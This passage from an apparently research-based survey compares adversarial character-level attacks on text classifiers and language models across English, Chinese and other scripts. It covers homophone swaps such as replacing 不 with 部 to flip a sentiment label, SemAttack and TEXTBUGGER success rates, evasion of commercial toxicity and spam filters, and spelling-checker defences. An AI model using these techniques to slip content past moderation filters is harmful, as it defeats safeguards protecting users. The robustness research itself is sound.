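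This trade-off does not always hold. On news text, homophones were the most successful single substitution and preserved the label best, though they ranked only third for fluency.

The similarity limit is itself designed around word meaning, and it suits Chinese poorly. On reviews, it lowered the success rate of homophones by 25 percentage points, although readers rated them highest. A sentence encoder registers a change in meaning when the character changes, whereas a reader can sound the word out. The limit is meant to approximate a reader's judgment, but here it rejected many texts that a reader would probably have accepted.

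Deleting a character, as attacks on English do, can change the meaning of a Chinese word for the reader as well as the model. For example, deleting 不 from 不好 ("not good") leaves 好 ("good"). The homophone attack instead replaced 不 with 部, which means "department" but sounds like 不, so a reader can still understand "not good". Together with one other homophone in the same review, this changed the model's prediction from 99 per cent "negative" to 89 per cent "positive".

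### One attack in two languages

In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) ran the same white-box attack in English and Chinese. Like AdvChar, it searches by adjusting embeddings, but each replacement must come from a short list of typing errors, synonyms from the WordNet database, or words that BERT represents similarly in similar contexts. The English typing errors are TEXTBUGGER's edits, and the Chinese ones are lookalikes and up to five homophones per character. The table gives success rates in per cent against BERT classifiers.

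| Replacements from | English restaurant and shop reviews (Yelp) | English inference (SNLI) | Chinese news | Chinese WeChat accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 42.4 | 21.2 | 96.6 | 86.0 |
| Synonyms | 84.6 | 53.8 | 15.6 | 32.8 |
| Words from similar contexts | 91.3 | 90.2 | 95.0 | 96.8 |
| All three lists | 97.6 | 92.6 | 99.0 | 98.7 |

Typing errors were the weakest source of substitutions in English but among the strongest in Chinese, while synonyms ranked higher in English than in Chinese. The model's input units probably explain much of this. BERT receives a misspelled English word as several pieces, some of which may still help identify the word. In Chinese, a typing error replaces one ordinary character with another, whose well-trained embedding represents the wrong meaning. Chinese BERT also reads single characters, and a character that is only half of a word rarely has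 a synonym that can replace it.

Text length probably adds to the contrast, since the typing errors changed 4.7 per cent of the words in a Yelp review but 20.1 per cent of the characters in a Chinese news text.

People labelled altered text almost as accurately as clean text in both languages. They chose between the correct label and one wrong one, and were right for 95.6 per cent of the clean English reviews and 93.9 per cent of the altered ones. For Chinese news, the figures were 94.0 and 93.7 per cent. As with AdvChar's WeChat descriptions, a choice between two labels gives little evidence about whether the altered text preserved the details.

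### Spelling checkers

Spelling correction, the most effective defence against English letter edits, is much less effective in Chinese. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li and colleagues passed their altered texts through Microsoft's spelling checker and then resubmitted them to the services they were attacking. The table gives the success rates on film reviews against the 2018 versions of those services.

| Service or model | Before the spelling checker (%) | After it (%) |
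|---|---|---|
| Google | 70.1 | 22.2 |
| IBM | 97.1 | 27.1 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 32.2 |
| Amazon | 100.0 | 20.8 |
| fastText | 85.4 | 21.1 |

The gain on abusive comments was less even. The attack's success rate fell from 60.1 to 35.6 per cent against Google's Perspective, and from 61.8 to 14.8 per cent against IBM's classifier. The checker repaired fewer than 10 per cent of the replaced words, since replacing "foolish" with "silly" does not create a spelling mistake. Li and colleagues note that attackers could respond by replacing more words. They did not rerun the attack with the checker in place, so these figures cover only texts generated without it, not an adaptive attack.

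The two ordinary Chinese correctors in the TextShield tests did much worse, letting through 75 and 93 per cent of the transferred texts.

Word boundaries account for much of the difference. An English checker can split a text at the spaces, look up each string and flag "folish" because it isn't in the dictionary. It then looks for words one edit away, such as "foolish" and "polish", and uses the context to choose. Inserting a space rarely prevents detection, because "f oolish" still contains the non-word "oolish".

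Every character in 这糖很南吃 is valid on its own, so a dictionary can't flag anything until the program has divided the text into words. The wrong character can also disrupt that division, as in 拉圾 and 东西南吃. The corrector therefore has to judge how likely each character is in context, and an unusual but correct character can look like an error.

Korean, Arabic and Hindi put spaces between words, so the English method of checking words against a dictionary should work better there than in Chinese. Alshemali and Kalita's attack rejects any change that produces a known Arabic word, so a dictionary would find the errors it leaves. A checker would still miss की for कि, because both are Hindi words, and it would lose the word boundaries when Korean writers move the spaces.

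### Script, training data or tokenizer

If English models resist typing errors better than models for other languages, the cause could be the script, the amount of training text or the tokenizer. The broadest evidence is in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Its program, MulTypo, imitates typing errors on the standard keyboards of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with its neighbour in the same row, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It makes more errors in longer words and never changes numbers or the first letter of a word.

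The researchers tested 18 open models from three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2, on inference, multiple-choice questions, maths and translation. The table gives the relative loss in average score with one error per ten words. For example, Gemma's Arabic score fell from 51.3 to 46.3, a loss of 9.7 per cent. A negative figure means the score rose.

| Language | Script | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
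| English | Latin | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | Latin | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | Latin | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | Bengali-Assamese | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

The researchers conclude that English was consistently among the most robust languages, and that models do best with plentiful training text and a familiar script. This holds for Gemma and OLMo, but in the Qwen family, French, German, Russian and Arabic all lost less performance than English.

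Script alone cannot explain the figures. Greek has its own alphabet, yet it showed no loss in Gemma and a smaller loss than French or German in OLMo. The loss in Russian varied by model family, from 4.7 to 15.8 per cent.

The amount of training text explains more, but not everything. The OLMo models learned mainly from English text, and in that family French and German did no better than Bengali, despite their Latin letters. But Bengali's small loss is misleading because OLMo scored only 20.3 on clean Bengali text and had little accuracy left to lose. Russian remains an exception in Gemma, despite its ample training text.

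Differences in the tasks available for each language also distort the averages. Typing errors hardly affected inference but seriously reduced maths performance. The inference test has no Bengali version and the maths test has no Greek one, so Bengali looks more fragile and Greek more robust than they would if both were tested on the same tasks.

Qwen's results were more regular on a harder maths test with 60 problems per language. Its accuracy stayed fairly stable in English, German and French, but fell more in Russian and especially Bengali as the text contained more errors. Russian and Bengali use non-Latin scripts, and Bengali also has less training text, so this test cannot separate the effects of script and training data.

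MulTypo did not vary the tokenizer independently, so the evidence for its role comes from narrower experiments. Rom and Bar recovered most of the performance CAMeLBERT lost on undotted Arabic by changing only its vocabulary, without retraining the model, so part of that loss came from the tokenizer. The weak Bodo results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest that training text matters separately. Comparing the three causes would require training otherwise identical models on equal amounts of text in several scripts, which no study here did.

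Chinese is missing from the comparison because MulTypo models slips on single keys and cannot imitate pinyin input. The MulTypo paper suggests simulating both mistyped pinyin and wrongly chosen characters. READIN collected such errors from real typists, but only for Chinese, so the two studies do not provide a common scale for comparison.

### Why scores from two languages rarely compare

An attack's success rate can vary as much within one language as between languages. In an experiment by Liu, Cai and Qi, the same homophone attack succeeded on 50 per cent of shopping reviews and 86 per cent of news texts in the same language. In *SemAttack*, TEXTBUGGER's edits fooled BERT twice as often on Yelp reviews as on English inference examples. A gap of 30 percentage points between an English and a Chinese study could therefore come entirely from the choice of texts and models.

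Success rates are also calculated over different denominators, sometimes within one paper. Wang, Xu and colleagues define success as the share of altered texts with a wrong label. They report that accuracy on Yelp fell from 70.6 to 2.4 per cent, which fits a success rate of 97.6 per cent over all texts. But their synonym attack succeeded on only 15.6 per cent of Chinese news, although the classifier was wrong on 18.2 per cent of that news before any attack. That is hard to explain unless they left out the texts the classifier already got wrong. The contrast between English and Chinese typing errors holds either way. If the Yelp figure did include errors made before the attack, the English attack would be even weaker.

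Testing a second model only on texts that fooled the first can reverse the ranking of attacks. Typing errors fooled BERT on only 21.2 per cent of the English inference texts, the lowest rate of the three lists. When the researchers tested the texts on a larger model, DeBERTa, typing errors had the highest rate, 88.1 per cent. Since DeBERTa was 93 per cent accurate on clean text, this second test must have used only texts that had already fooled BERT. Multiplying the two rates suggests that typing errors fooled both models on about 19 per cent of the original texts, compared with about 72 per cent for words from similar contexts.

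The length of the candidate list matters too. *SemAttack* tries about 12 replacements per English word, while BERT-Attack, an English attack that takes its replacements from BERT, tries 48. In attacks on BERT without access to its parameters, BERT-Attack succeeded more often, which Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute to its longer list. They also found that BERT-Attack sometimes replaced a word with its opposite.

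Reader scores are also hard to compare. Five annotators rated *SemAttack*'s altered texts 3.5 out of 5 in English and 3.8 in Chinese. HotFlip, which didn't use a list to keep its replacements close in meaning, also scored 3.8 in Chinese, higher than any attack compared in English. The Chinese texts were probably easier to alter without lowering the score, or the Chinese annotators were more lenient, so the scores can rank attacks within a language but not across languages.

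How natural simulated typing errors look varies by language. Readers judged 10.0 of 15 English sentences with MulTypo's errors natural, compared with 4.8 for random errors, but in Arabic random errors did slightly better, 6.6 to 6.0. The performance losses measured in Arabic therefore come from errors that readers found no more natural than random ones. Results also depend on the kind of error. On maths questions with seven errors per ten words, a Gemma model scored 38.8 with MulTypo's errors, 16.4 with mistakes from Wikipedia's edit history and 12.0 with random errors. MulTypo leaves numbers unchanged, which may explain part of its higher score.

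### Conclusions that survive the move

The best-supported general finding is that an attack's success depends heavily on its search. When Li and colleagues altered a random tenth of the words in English texts, the label changed on 0.5 to 2.7 per cent of the texts, while their white-box search succeeded on 80 to 95 per cent. AdvChar's random replacements in Chinese had almost as little effect. In both languages, then, a model's tolerance of accidental errors is a poor guide to its resistance to an attack.

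Altered texts in both English and Chinese also transfer to models they were not designed to attack, though far less often than they fool their original target. Between 15 and 54 per cent of TEXTBUGGER's English texts fooled other models, including commercial services, and 30 per cent of Argot's Chinese spam got past Baidu's filter.

Training on altered texts helps models resist attacks in both English and Chinese, but the size of the gain does not carry over. After such training in English, the TEXTBUGGER attack by Li and colleagues succeeded 11 to 28 per cent of the time. The combined attack by Liu, Cai and Qi still succeeded on 60.3 per cent of Chinese reviews, down from 87.5. Liu, Cai and Qi used a harder test, rerunning their attack on the retrained model, whereas Li and colleagues appear to have checked theirs on existing altered texts. The 49 per cent reduction that Liu, Cai and Qi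 highlight is relative and applies only to the attack using shared components alone, whose success rate fell from 31.0 to 15.7 per cent.

The English ranking of edits does not carry over to other scripts, nor does the assumption that readers can still understand a text after one letter changes. If a developer translated an English robustness test into Hindi or Chinese and applied the same insertions, deletions and swaps, some edits would change a sentence's meaning, and the test would count correct readings of the new sentence as errors.
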